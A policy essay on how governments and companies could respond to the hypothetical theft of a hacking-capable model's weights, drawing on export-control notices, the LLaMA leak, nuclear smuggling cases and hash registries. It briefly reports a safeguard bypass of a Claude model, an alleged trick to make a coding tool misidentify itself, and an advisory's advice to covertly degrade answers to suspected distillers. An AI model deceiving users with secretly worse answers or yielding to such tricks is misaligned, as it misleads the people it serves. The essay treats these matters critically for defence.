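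In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi also agreed that neither government would carry out or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They planned regular talks and a hotline for raising any requests that went unanswered. American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement. The agreement's wording would also leave room for argument over Model K, because a government could say it took the model for defence.

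An American notice could therefore reach Beijing within hours in 2026, but no treaty or agreement between the two countries appears to set a form for it, designate an official who would recognise what it was about, or require a reply in time to save the records. A request for cooperation would have little chance if the Chinese government had ordered the theft. The chances would be better if criminals had stolen the model for themselves, because a model that is good at hacking can attack Chinese banks as easily as American ones. The notice could therefore describe the danger and name the server without accusing anyone. Similarly, under the early notification convention, a state can warn its neighbours of a radioactive cloud without admitting fault.

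## Warning suppliers through export-control notices

Whoever holds Model K needs computers to run it, and if one supplier turns them away, they can try another. Denial notices are meant to solve this problem in ordinary trade, but governments send them slowly, and the companies that make the sales don't normally see them.

### How a refusal reaches other governments

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), but each government decides for itself which exports to allow. The Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) set out what a member should do after refusing an export.

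Suppose a company in country A wants to sell ten thermal cameras to a trading firm in a country outside the arrangement. The cameras are on the Sensitive List, a shorter list of items that members watch more closely. A's officials suspect that the firm is buying for an army, and they refuse a licence on 1 March. They should tell all other members within 30 days, and within 60 days (by 30 April) at the latest. The notice gives the names and addresses of the buyer, any agent and the final user, along with the quantity, the stated use and the reason for refusing.

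The trading firm then asks a company in country B for the same cameras. B can approve the sale and only has to tell the other members, again within 30 to 60 days, that it has licensed a transaction "essentially identical" to one another member refused in the past three years. If B approves the sale on 10 May, the others may not hear of it until 9 July, by which time the cameras will probably have arrived.

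The rules for most other dual-use goods are weaker. Members report refusals to export them only as totals, twice a year, and the suggested contents of the reports don't include the buyer's name. Members don't have to report refusing a sale to a fellow member. The Wassenaar Arrangement's website lists Russia among its 42 members, so a government that turns down a Russian buyer has no duty under the arrangement to warn anyone.

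The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has a stricter rule. In 1992 its members agreed to exchange notices of refused dual-use exports, and to consult the government that issued the notice before approving such an export, according to its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), an account of the group's history and rules. Under this rule, B would have to talk to A before approving the sale, and A could explain suspicions it had not wanted to put in writing. B could still approve the sale afterwards.

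| | Wassenaar Arrangement | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 42, including Russia but not China | 48, including both |
| Deadline for reporting a refusal | 30 to 60 days for sensitive items; totals twice a year for the rest | The published dual-use guidelines set no number of days |
| Before approving a sale that another member refused | No duty to consult | Consult the member that refused |
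| After approving it | Tell all members within 30 to 60 days (sensitive items only) | The published guidelines set no separate rule |
| Who decides | Each government | Each government; the guidelines are not legally binding |

The duty to consult protects the member that refused. If B takes the sale, A's company loses money, the buyer gets the goods anyway, and A may be less willing to refuse next time. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), members should also consider whether anyone has refused the buyer before, and whether the buyer has diverted earlier purchases or bought goods in secret.

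Both procedures work only if a licensing official sees the deal. A company exporting a controlled machine has to apply for a licence, so an official can compare the buyer with earlier notices, but a company renting out a server for an afternoon usually doesn't apply for one. Wassenaar members also treat the notices as privileged diplomatic communications, so the hosting company dealing with Model K's new holder would not have read them.

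### Lists that companies can check

Companies can check the public lists of restricted buyers themselves. The best known is the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and people. A seller needs a licence to send them some or all of the goods that American export law covers, and the department often refuses to grant one.

Here too, a company can win the sales that its competitors refuse. After the department tightened its rules on sales to Huawei in August 2020, two of the three main makers of hard disks stopped supplying the company. The third, Seagate, kept selling and became Huawei's only source. According to the department, it sold Huawei more than 7.4 million disks, worth about $1.1 billion, in just over a year. Publishing the rule did not prevent these sales, and Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty in 2023, well after the disks had been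 delivered.

A list of names can also miss intermediaries and new companies, and the Entity List mainly restricts goods, software and technology rather than online services. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, now called Z.AI, to the list in January 2025, but the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that the company had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

The department relies partly on companies to report themselves. A seller that discovers it has broken the rules can submit a voluntary disclosure, which officials count in its favour when they set the penalty. Since 2023 the department has also treated deliberately not disclosing a significant violation as a reason for a higher penalty. A register of stolen weights could likewise combine leniency for companies that report themselves with higher penalties for those that choose not to disclose significant violations.

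### How well the notices work

Reporting of refusals has been patchy. In 2002, American government auditors found that the United States had failed to report 27 refusals to the Australia Group, the equivalent regime for chemical and biological goods, over about six years. Without those reports, other members had no notice of the refusals and so couldn't consult the United States about them.

The NSG adopted its dual-use rules partly because evidence emerged in the early 1990s that a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had bought uncontrolled dual-use items for a secret weapons programme. The NSG's own account doesn't name the country, which was Iraq. A. Q. Khan's network, which sold centrifuge technology, later got round the group by having parts made in Malaysia, which wasn't a member. In October 2003 the authorities diverted a Libya-bound ship carrying some of these parts. Intelligence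 services had been following the network, so the interception wasn't the result of denial notices.

The figures for AI chips are also discouraging. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That wide range shows how little anyone knew about the scale of the smuggling. In December 2025, the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and had relabelled some of them with a made-up company's name.

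We cannot tell from these cases how much the regimes prevent, because nobody can count the buyers who gave up or never applied. The NSG observes that almost all its members' refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside international inspection. Officials may be refusing the right buyers, or they may be noticing only the obvious ones.

### When sending a file counts as an export

Export law has long covered more than physical goods. Under American rules, emailing controlled technology abroad is an export. Showing it to a foreign national inside the United States, such as by handing a controlled design to a foreign colleague, also counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

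Model weights fit the NSG guidelines' definition of "technology" better than their definition of "software". The guidelines define software as a collection of programs, and a program as a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. A file of weights contains numbers and no instructions, so it probably falls outside that definition. Technology means specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, but the NSG's list consists of equipment and materials for nuclear programmes.

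US law does not treat sending unclassified technology abroad as an export if the sender encrypts it end to end and meets certain other conditions. Giving someone the decryption key can then be the controlled act. The same rule would suit model weights, and the proposed report form already has an entry for stolen keys.

Most export rules also exempt published information. The NSG exempts technology and software made available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". If that wording applied to weights, a thief could argue that posting Model K on a file-sharing site had ended the controls on it. A rule for weights should exempt published weights only if the owner agreed to their publication.

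Under the guidelines, a supplier should also obtain the buyer's assurance, before approving a transfer, that the item "or any replica thereof" will not go into a nuclear weapon or an uninspected nuclear programme. Suppliers also seek a right of consent before certain buyers pass on an item or a replica. The replica wording has limited use in nuclear trade because machine tools are difficult to copy, but in a contract for hosting a model it would cover the main risk, which is copying.

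### The American attempts to control weights

The United States tried to control weights directly in January 2025, when the Biden administration's rule on the spread of AI technology added entry 4E091 to the American control list. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It classed weights as technology (the "E" in 4E091) rather than software. Exporters would have needed a licence for most destinations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. The rule would have covered Model K, which was trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

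The rule exempted published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that this left most open-source development outside the controls. That is true, but there seems to be little use in licensing the export of a file that anyone can download. The exemption for weaker closed models also meant that controls on a closed model would end once an open-weight model surpassed it, and a similar end date would suit a register of thefts.

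On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The administration promised a replacement. The law firm Jenner & Block's note *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* listed possible versions, including a stricter worldwide licensing system and targeted controls on places where smugglers trade in chips.

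The next attempt targeted two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend all access to them by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes the order as requiring a licence to export the models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

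According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's concern seemed to be a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had stolen the weights. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, known software flaws, and it said that other public models could find them without a bypass. This account comes from a company whose product the government had just blocked. Anthropic also said that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, so the government's side is harder to judge.

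Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The law firm advised customers to check for indirect access as well, such as through a sales tool or coding program that automatically sends requests to the model. An employee abroad could use a restricted model through such a tool without knowing it.

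The order also stretched the meaning of "export". A customer of a hosted model sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. For years, American officials had treated renting out computing power as a service rather than an export of the machine or its software. The theft of Model K is closer to an ordinary export, because a file left the country.

The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards, and access returned on 1 July. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that denying rivals access to AI speeds up their efforts to replace it. They note that Z.AI released an open-weight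 model, GLM-5.2, the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders.

Z.AI could not have built that model overnight, so the timing shows only that the company saw a marketing opportunity. The broader point about substitutes is stronger. This is the undercutting problem again, because the United States could order Anthropic to stop but could not make a Chinese supplier hold back. Substitutes matter less when a stolen model is well ahead of anything available.

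Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. Some of those staff have become American citizens, so the share who are foreign nationals must be lower. Even so, a similar ban after a theft could remove some of the engineers tracing it.

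By October 2026 the administration had not published the framework for early government access to frontier models that it was drafting under a June executive order. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. A developer would need to know the last of these before letting a foreign laboratory test a suspect copy against the original.

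Export controls on weights could be useful against the people a thief deals with, although they cannot stop the thief himself, who will not apply for a licence. American export law forbids anyone to buy, store, move or service an item it covers while knowing that somebody has exported it illegally. If sending Model K abroad required a licence, a host that knowingly kept the stolen file could be breaking that law, even if no other law made possession a crime. The law would be harder to enforce against a host with no business in the United States.

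### The distillation advisory as a warning list

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued an advisory that gave companies something closer to a shared warning. In it, the agencies accuse six Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.AI, of large-scale distillation, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, reported the accusations on 9 September, including which American models each company had allegedly targeted.

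The agencies name the companies and describe their methods. They say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, used resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them. MiniMax allegedly also tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

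The agencies recommend that American AI companies look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their full allowance. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the answers less useful for training. Finally, they advise companies to compare information with other developers, cloud platforms and resellers, because a campaign spread over five providers may look harmless to each one.

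The advisory is of limited use as a list of names. It gives full legal names for only four of the six companies, and a supplier checking customers against it would miss anyone who bought through a reseller, as the agencies say these companies did. The descriptions of behaviour are more useful because they still apply when a customer gives a false name. A notice about stolen weights should likewise include the customer's payment details, addresses and habits.

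One entry raises doubts about how carefully the agencies compiled the list. It includes GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot AI allegedly distilled, even though OpenAI had published that model's weights under a permissive licence. Moonshot may have used the model improperly, but training on the answers of a freely available model is not obviously an attack on anyone.

Critics also dispute whether distillation is wrong. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, criticises the US government for calling American laboratories' training on the world's writing fair use, but Chinese laboratories' training on American models' answers a malicious attack. Governments that agree with her may ignore a warning about distillation. They would have less reason to ignore one about a break-in, which nearly every country treats as a crime.

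The advisory is labelled TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may read it, including the companies it accuses. TLP is a common system for marking how far recipients may share security information. For stolen weights, a label such as AMBER+STRICT would be better, because it keeps information inside the recipient's own organisation.

### Tracking chips that go astray

Some officials hope to track AI chips after sale instead of relying on the buyer's promises. A chip can contain a secret key that is hard to extract or copy. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so:

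maximum distance = 300 km × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore replies to a server there within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 300 kilometres from that server. It cannot be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, because the signal would need at least 30 milliseconds for the round trip. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can also cause delays. If the chip doesn't reply, it may be in a smuggler's warehouse or switched off.

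In late 2025, Nvidia said it had developed optional software that could help show where its chips were, though smugglers would presumably not install it. The proposed Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require a location check for exported advanced chips. As introduced, it would also require exporters to tell the Commerce Department promptly if they received credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its declared location, had gone to an unauthorised user, or showed signs of tampering. Export rules already prohibit a seller from knowingly continuing to service a diverted chip.

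The duty to report diversion would carry over well to weights, because a host or customer can tell the developer that a copy is in the wrong place. The location check does not carry over, because Model K's file has no key tied to a single copy and an unplugged disk cannot respond to a message. A developer could add a program that reports its location whenever the model runs, but the thief could delete the program and keep the weights.

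### A notice about Model K

In the invented case, the foreign host hands over its records on 4 May, after the formal request of 20 April. The records show that the customer who received the stolen data used the name of a small firm, Company Q, and a particular payment account. The victim's government shares these details with a few trusted governments.

The next day, a cloud company in a third country turns away a customer who wants a large block of AI chips at once and won't explain who will use them. The company reports the refusal to its government, which recognises the payment account and sends a notice on 6 May. Most of the fields below come from Wassenaar's form for sensitive items, but the last four are additions.

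| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| From | Government of the third country |
| Item and quantity | Three-month rental of a large block of AI chips |
| Customer | Account in the name of Company Q; registration number, payment account and contact address attached |
| Agent | Reseller that placed the order |
| Stated use | "Customer-service software" |
| Reason for refusal | Customer would not identify the final user; payment account matches one in a theft investigation |
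| Strength of evidence | Payment match confirmed; Company Q's own involvement unconfirmed |
| Action requested | Hold matching orders and ask the named official before accepting them |
| Handling | Recipient's organisation only; do not tell the customer |
| Expiry | 5 June, unless the government renews it |

The notice omits Model K and its abilities because most recipients only need to recognise the customer. Hosting companies receive the model's hashes separately.

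*Cloud companies* should search for the payment account, address and reseller among accounts opened since 28 February, when the intruder first used the stolen password. They should hold any matching new order, keep the records and contact the official. They should not close an existing account before the police have had a chance to respond, because that would alert the customer to move. The notice does not permit them to read the customer's private files, which may require a court order.

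*Model hosts* should compare the hashes with those of stored files and new uploads. If a file matches, the host should take it out of public view, preserve the uploader's records and report the match. A suspicious upload of about the right size may need a fingerprint test even if no hash matches. A match on the customer's name alone is no reason to remove unrelated models.

Chip sellers, who don't need the hashes of the stolen weights, should check unshipped orders, including those through resellers, and ask for a signed statement of who will use the chips and where. Under the NSG guidelines, suppliers should obtain a similar statement from buyers of nuclear-related goods. A seller that has already delivered chips to the customer should report their serial numbers and the delivery address.

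The consultation rule matters more here than in nuclear trade, since a customer can approach dozens of cloud companies in a morning. If 50 companies receive the notice and 49 turn Company Q away, Company Q can still rent from the fiftieth. A company that wants to accept the order should therefore have to ask the official first. If it receives no answer within two working days, it should be free to decide, so that a slow office cannot block a customer indefinitely. Companies should consult the government rather than each other, because agreeing among themselves to boycott a customer may break competition law.

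A deadline of 30 to 60 days would make little sense for this notice. The third country's government sent it the day after the refusal, but that was 58 days after the theft. The government could have warned suppliers sooner if somebody had linked the payment account to the theft earlier. During the first weeks, a notice could have included only the address of the receiving server and the pattern of the transfer, without a customer's name.

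### If Company Q is innocent

Company Q may have had nothing to do with the theft. An intruder could have stolen its password or payment details, as intruders stole other credentials at Fireworks AI and TinaCloud, or opened a fake account in its name. The notice would then lead suppliers to cut off a company that was itself a victim, and they would not be allowed to tell it why.

Governments sometimes list companies on thin evidence. In January 2021 the US Defense Department put the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi on a list of companies linked to China's military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. Xiaomi's shares fell by about a tenth the next day. The department's main evidence was an award to the founder and the company's investments in 5G and AI. In March a federal judge blocked the listing, finding that this evidence was unlikely to be enough, and in May the department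 agreed to remove the company. Unlike Xiaomi, a small firm named in a confidential notice would not know that it had been named and could not afford the lawyers to challenge it.

The agencies' advice on distillation carries a similar risk. If a developer secretly gives worse answers to a suspected distiller that is really a hospital with an unusually busy account, the hospital may rely on those answers without knowing that anything is wrong. If the developer refused the requests instead, the hospital would notice and could complain.

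Leaving out every name would avoid the risk to Company Q but give suppliers almost nothing to look for. Listing the payment account is a good compromise for the first notice, since it is more specific than a name and doesn't amount to accusing anyone. The government should add the firm's name only if suppliers need it to find related orders, and should state separately what it knows about the account and about the firm.

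The response should also depend on the evidence. A payment match justifies a two-day delay and some questions. A longer refusal should require more evidence, such as proof that someone at the firm handled the stolen file. The firm should then be told about the restriction, unless that would endanger the investigation, and an independent official should review the evidence.

Expiry dates limit the damage from undetected mistakes. Wassenaar's rule on identical sales looks back three years, and an innocent firm that stayed under suspicion for that long would lose three years of normal business. If notices instead expired after 30 days unless an official renewed them, the firm would lose 30 days. The government should also keep a list of everyone who received each notice, so that it can send them a correction if Company Q turns out to be another victim.

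## Limiting the spread of something that can be copied

A supplier warning can stop Company Q from renting computers, but whoever used its account may already have given Model K to others. Even if nobody can recover every copy, governments and companies can slow its spread and limit how much people can do with it.

### What copying changes

A thief who sells Model K to ten buyers gives each of them all one trillion weights and keeps a full set himself, whereas 100 grams of stolen uranium divided evenly among ten buyers leaves each with only 10 grams. The developer's own file looks the same as before the theft. Radiation detectors don't react to a disk in a suitcase, and a file sent over the internet doesn't pass a border post. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once somebody has released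 the weights.

Suppose investigators have a 90% chance of finding each copy, and finding one doesn't help them find another. The chance of finding all of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself once for every copy:

| Copies in existence | Chance of finding all of them | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 35% | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5 |

Investigators would need a 98.6% chance of finding each copy to have an even chance of finding all fifty copies. The real odds may be better, because a seized list of buyers could lead police to many copies at once. But investigators usually don't know how many copies exist, so after finding nine, they can't tell whether there is a tenth.

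The number of copies can grow while investigators search for them. If every holder gives the file to one new person each week, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten weeks. If investigators remove 40% of the copies at the end of each week, the total still grows by a factor of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 a week, but after ten weeks there are only about six copies on average. Removing copies can therefore be well worth the effort even when investigators can't expect to find them all.

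### The LLaMA leak

The leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 is the best-known case of weights spreading in public without the developer's permission.

- **24 February:** Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. It came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights.
- **3 March:** Somebody posted a download link on the forum 4chan. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that somebody also asked Meta to add the link to its own GitHub page.
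- **10 March:** The programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program for running such models on ordinary computers.
- **Mid-March:** Researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a chatbot they had made by fine-tuning LLaMA.
- **20 March:** Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) asked GitHub to remove one repository (a project's collection of files) and claimed that all or most of its copies infringed equally. GitHub applied the request to all 403 repositories in the network.
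- **6 June:** In a U.S. Senate (2023) letter, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta how many researchers it had approved and what it had done to track the model.
- **18 July:** Meta published the weights of Llama 2, a better model, for almost anyone to download.

Meta's request came 17 days after the link appeared. The largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a home connection of 100 megabits per second can download it in about three hours. The link used BitTorrent, in which people downloading a file also share pieces of it with one another, so there was no central server to shut down. GitHub's removals probably made the model harder to find for people who had not yet looked for it, but they did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

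Derived models made the leak even harder to contain. According to the senators, Stanford took Alpaca, its fine-tuned version of Meta's model, offline soon after release because it gave incorrect and troubling answers. The Stanford team didn't need the leaked copy, since academics could apply to Meta for access, but anyone who had downloaded the leaked file could fine-tune it in the same way.

Chris Meserole, then at the Brookings Institution, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all" because it was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta kept its policy of open research. The release of Llama 2 made the problem largely irrelevant after four and a half months.

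The leak seems to have caused no disaster. The misuse the senators could cite by June included fake profiles and automated conversations on the dating app Tinder. This is weak evidence about Model K, which is far more capable and, in the invented case, very good at hacking.

### Nuclear weapon designs on Swiss computers

Nuclear investigators have faced the same problem with weapon designs. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003, it handed over a nearly complete set of warhead blueprints and manuals it had bought from A. Q. Khan's network. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that officials put the set under IAEA seal and moved it to Washington.

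In 2004, Swiss investigators seized computer files from three members of the network, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco. The files were encrypted, but the investigators eventually found designs for smaller and more advanced warheads. Albright thought these would have suited Iran and North Korea, which both needed a warhead small enough for their missiles. Pakistan denied that any foreigner had access to its designs.

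The Swiss justice ministry learned in July 2006 that it was holding weapon plans. On 14 November 2007 the government ordered officials to destroy everything they had seized from the Tinners, including material that had nothing to do with warheads. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, put the total at about 500 gigabytes, in some 900,000 files on more than 80 drives. That is half the size of Model K. (Albright's earlier report mentioned only "over 1,000 megabytes", perhaps because it was counting a small part of the material.)

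Crail reports in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* that the IAEA oversaw the destruction and that the Swiss president announced it in May 2008, saying the aim was to keep the plans from terrorists. A diplomat told Crail that a country able to protect hundreds of thousands of bank accounts "can guard a few CDs", and suspected that the government wanted to hide the Tinners' work for Western intelligence services. In the Swiss Parliament's *Fall Tinner* (2009), the committee that oversees Swiss intelligence called the destruction disproportionate, arguing that there was no concrete threat and that the government could have improved the security of the plans.

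The government failed to destroy even all of its own copies. The Swiss Parliament's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010) describes how, on 16 December 2008, a prosecutor found a forgotten set of 39 binders, including weapon plans, in his own office's locked archive. Finding it had taken 13 months and luck. Police had made the extra set in 2006 to save the prosecutors some photocopying, and it had gone into the archive for lack of space. More copies of documents from the case had reached the federal courts through appeals.

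The secrecy of the destruction order contributed to this. Albright and Rietz point out that it made a search of the whole government difficult, since officials who didn't know about the order couldn't report that they had a copy. Switzerland had also shared evidence with other governments, foreign advisers and the IAEA, and the order did not apply to them.

Copies held by the smugglers were a bigger worry. Crail mentions reports that investigators had found the advanced design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. The Tinners refused to say where else the designs were, and a senior IAEA official told Albright that other people were bound to have received them. By seizing a computer, investigators could show that the Tinners had the files, but not that they had never sent them to anyone. When a Swiss court convicted all three Tinners in 2012, Albright and Rietz wrote that the men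 were suspected of still having secret designs.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on Libya, concluded that much of the network's sensitive information was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread. The agency found this especially disturbing for weapon designs. The Jerusalem Post reported that a potentially unlimited number of customers could get the material.

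Destroying the Swiss files removed one place the designs could leak from, but it also damaged the criminal case. The judges accepted a plea bargain for the Tinners even though they thought the sentences too light, partly because a full trial might have collapsed. Destroying a seized copy of Model K would harm a prosecution less, because the developer still has the original and can compare it with the hashes that police recorded.

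### The hardware a thief needs

A stolen model does nothing until somebody loads it into the memory of suitable processors, just as a warhead design is no use as a weapon without plutonium or highly enriched uranium. A common type of AI processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Model K, at 1,000 gigabytes, needs at least 13 of them. If the holder compresses each weight to half a byte, the file shrinks to 500 gigabytes and fits on 7 processors.

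The processors also need working memory for the text they are handling and for intermediate results. The amount depends on how many people use the model at once and how long their texts are. The last column assumes that it adds a fifth to the total:

| Version of Model K | Size | Processors for the weights alone | With working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight | 1,000 GB | 13 | 15 |
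| Half a byte per weight | 500 GB | 7 | 8 |

A single standard server holds eight processors. Renting one at an assumed $3 per processor per hour would cost $576 a day, which a small criminal group could afford. The compressed version would need only four of some newer processors, which have 192 gigabytes of memory each. The holder could even run the model in a computer's ordinary memory, without any AI processors, but it would answer much more slowly.

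Hardware therefore does little to prevent a thief from using Model K, but it makes large-scale use much harder. A thief who wanted to run 1,000 copies at once, perhaps to attack thousands of companies, would need 8,000 processors at a cost of $576,000 a day. Few criminals own that many, and a cloud company would normally want to know a good deal about a customer who ordered them.

### What cloud companies could refuse

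A cloud company knows who pays, how many processors the customer rents and how much data goes in and out. It usually doesn't know which model the customer is running, and an order for eight processors looks like any other small company's order. The company could compare stored files with the hashes on a register, but a thief can defeat this check by encrypting or compressing the file before uploading it. Some processors also encrypt their memory, so the cloud company can't read it.

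Cloud companies can therefore mostly refuse only customers they have another reason to suspect, such as a payment account listed in a confidential notice. Even then, the probabilities multiply as they do for recovery. If each of 50 companies has a 90% chance of recognising and refusing a customer, the chance that all 50 do so is only 0.5%.

Refusals still have some value. On average, about nine companies would refuse the customer before one agreed, and each of them could report the date, an address and a method of payment. A thief who wanted 8,000 processors would also have far fewer companies to choose from.

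Refusing service loses most of its effect when the holder of stolen weights already owns a suitable server. Eight 700-watt processors draw 5.6 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric kettles, so the server won't stand out on an electricity bill. Export controls may make it harder for some buyers to accumulate many chips, but they don't remove servers already sold. Refusing service is therefore most useful against criminals without their own equipment and almost useless against a government with its own data centres.

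### Removing files from hosts

Copyright owners already routinely get files taken off American websites by sending the host a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The host normally removes the material to avoid liability. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* reports that GitHub removed 47,228 projects in 2025, more than in any previous year.

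The takedown procedure is poorly suited to a secret theft. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, the company posts notices in a public repository and sends the affected user a link. A developer who used a takedown notice to remove the first copy of Model K would make the theft public and warn the uploader. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, because a training program, rather than a human author, sets their values.

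Takedowns can also remove too much. In spring 2026, the source code (not model weights) of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code leaked and spread on GitHub. Anthropic's notice named one repository and nearly 100 copies of it, but GitHub disabled about 8,100 because the notice alleged that all or most of the copies infringed equally. Ars Technica reported that many of them were legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had made public. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one developer lost a copy that contained only his own proposed edit and none of the leaked code.

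The companies soon reversed the mistake, but Ars Technica still thought Anthropic had little hope of stopping the leaked code from spreading. GitHub had used the same shortcut for LLaMA in 2023, treating a whole family of copies alike. This is quick, which matters after a leak, but with weights it could take down thousands of legitimate models built from an open-weight relative of the stolen one. Checking each file against a hash would avoid most of these errors.

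### Registries built for copyable files

The closest thing to a working register of forbidden files is used to detect images of child sexual abuse. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA, a program that recognises known images. It converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it to a standard size, divides it into a grid and records how the brightness changes in each part. Unlike an ordinary hash, the resulting code stays nearly the same if someone resizes the picture or changes a few pixels.

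Child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain, examine reported images and add the codes of illegal ones to a list. Participating companies compare new uploads with the list, block any match and report it. American law requires online companies to report such images when they find them but doesn't require them to search for them.

These lists were designed from the start for images that can be copied. Nobody expects to recover an image or close its entry, because the same picture may reappear for decades. One entry lets many companies block the image, whereas a takedown notice applies to one web address at a time. A company can receive the whole list without receiving any of the images.

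A later service, StopNCII, is an even better precedent for secret weights. It helps adults whose intimate pictures somebody has shared, or threatens to share, without consent. The person computes a hash of the picture on their own device and sends only the hash, so the service never receives the picture. A developer could likewise compute Model K's hashes itself and never give the register a copy of the weights.

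Some features of the image lists don't carry over:

- **Altered copies.** To catch fine-tuned or compressed versions of a model, hosts would need the slower and less certain fingerprint tests.
- **Legal status.** Possessing child abuse images is a crime in most countries. Possessing a stolen model may not be, so some hosts would feel free to ignore the list.
- **Private channels.** Neither kind of list works on disks that people pass by hand, on files they encrypt before sending, or on BitTorrent, where no company receives the upload.

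A secret list is also open to abuse. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photographs on its customers' phones against codes for known images of child sexual abuse. It dropped the plan after critics warned that governments might demand that it add other pictures. A government could similarly try to get an open-weight model it disliked listed as stolen. An independent official should therefore check that every entry matches a reported theft, and the owner of a blocked file should be able to appeal.

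### Why delay is worth having

Delay matters more for model weights than for most stolen goods, because newer models soon overtake the stolen one. Suppose open-weight models will match Model K nine months after the theft. If the thief posts the weights immediately and 1,000 people a month download them, 9,000 people will have them by the end of the nine months. An average of 4,500 people will have them over that period, which gives 9 × 4,500 = 40,500 holder-months of access to abilities that are not otherwise available.

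Now suppose that police and hosts prevent the posting for four months. The number of holders then has only five months to grow and reaches 5,000, so the total is 5 × 2,500 = 12,500 holder-months. Delaying the posting for 44% of the period therefore prevents 69% of the access.

The developer still has the model, so it could use the time to let software companies and banks search their own systems with Model K and repair flaws before the thief or his customers find them. The owner of a stolen caesium source has no comparable option. Without such repairs, delay helps much less, since a model that can break into hospitals is just as dangerous when a hundred other models can do it too.

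The period of advantage may be getting shorter. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models is closing its AI capability gap with the United States. If open-weight models matched Model K after three months instead of nine, a four-month delay would outlast the advantage, and a response that took three months to organise would come too late.

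### A secret copy and a public one

A government that stole Model K for its own use would probably keep the file on its own machines and tell few people, so takedowns, hash lists and refusals by cloud companies would not affect it. The victim should assume that the other government can now do whatever Model K can do, repair the flaws the model can find, and guard the next model better. Announcing the theft publicly would add little to these measures and would show other intelligence services where to look for a copy.

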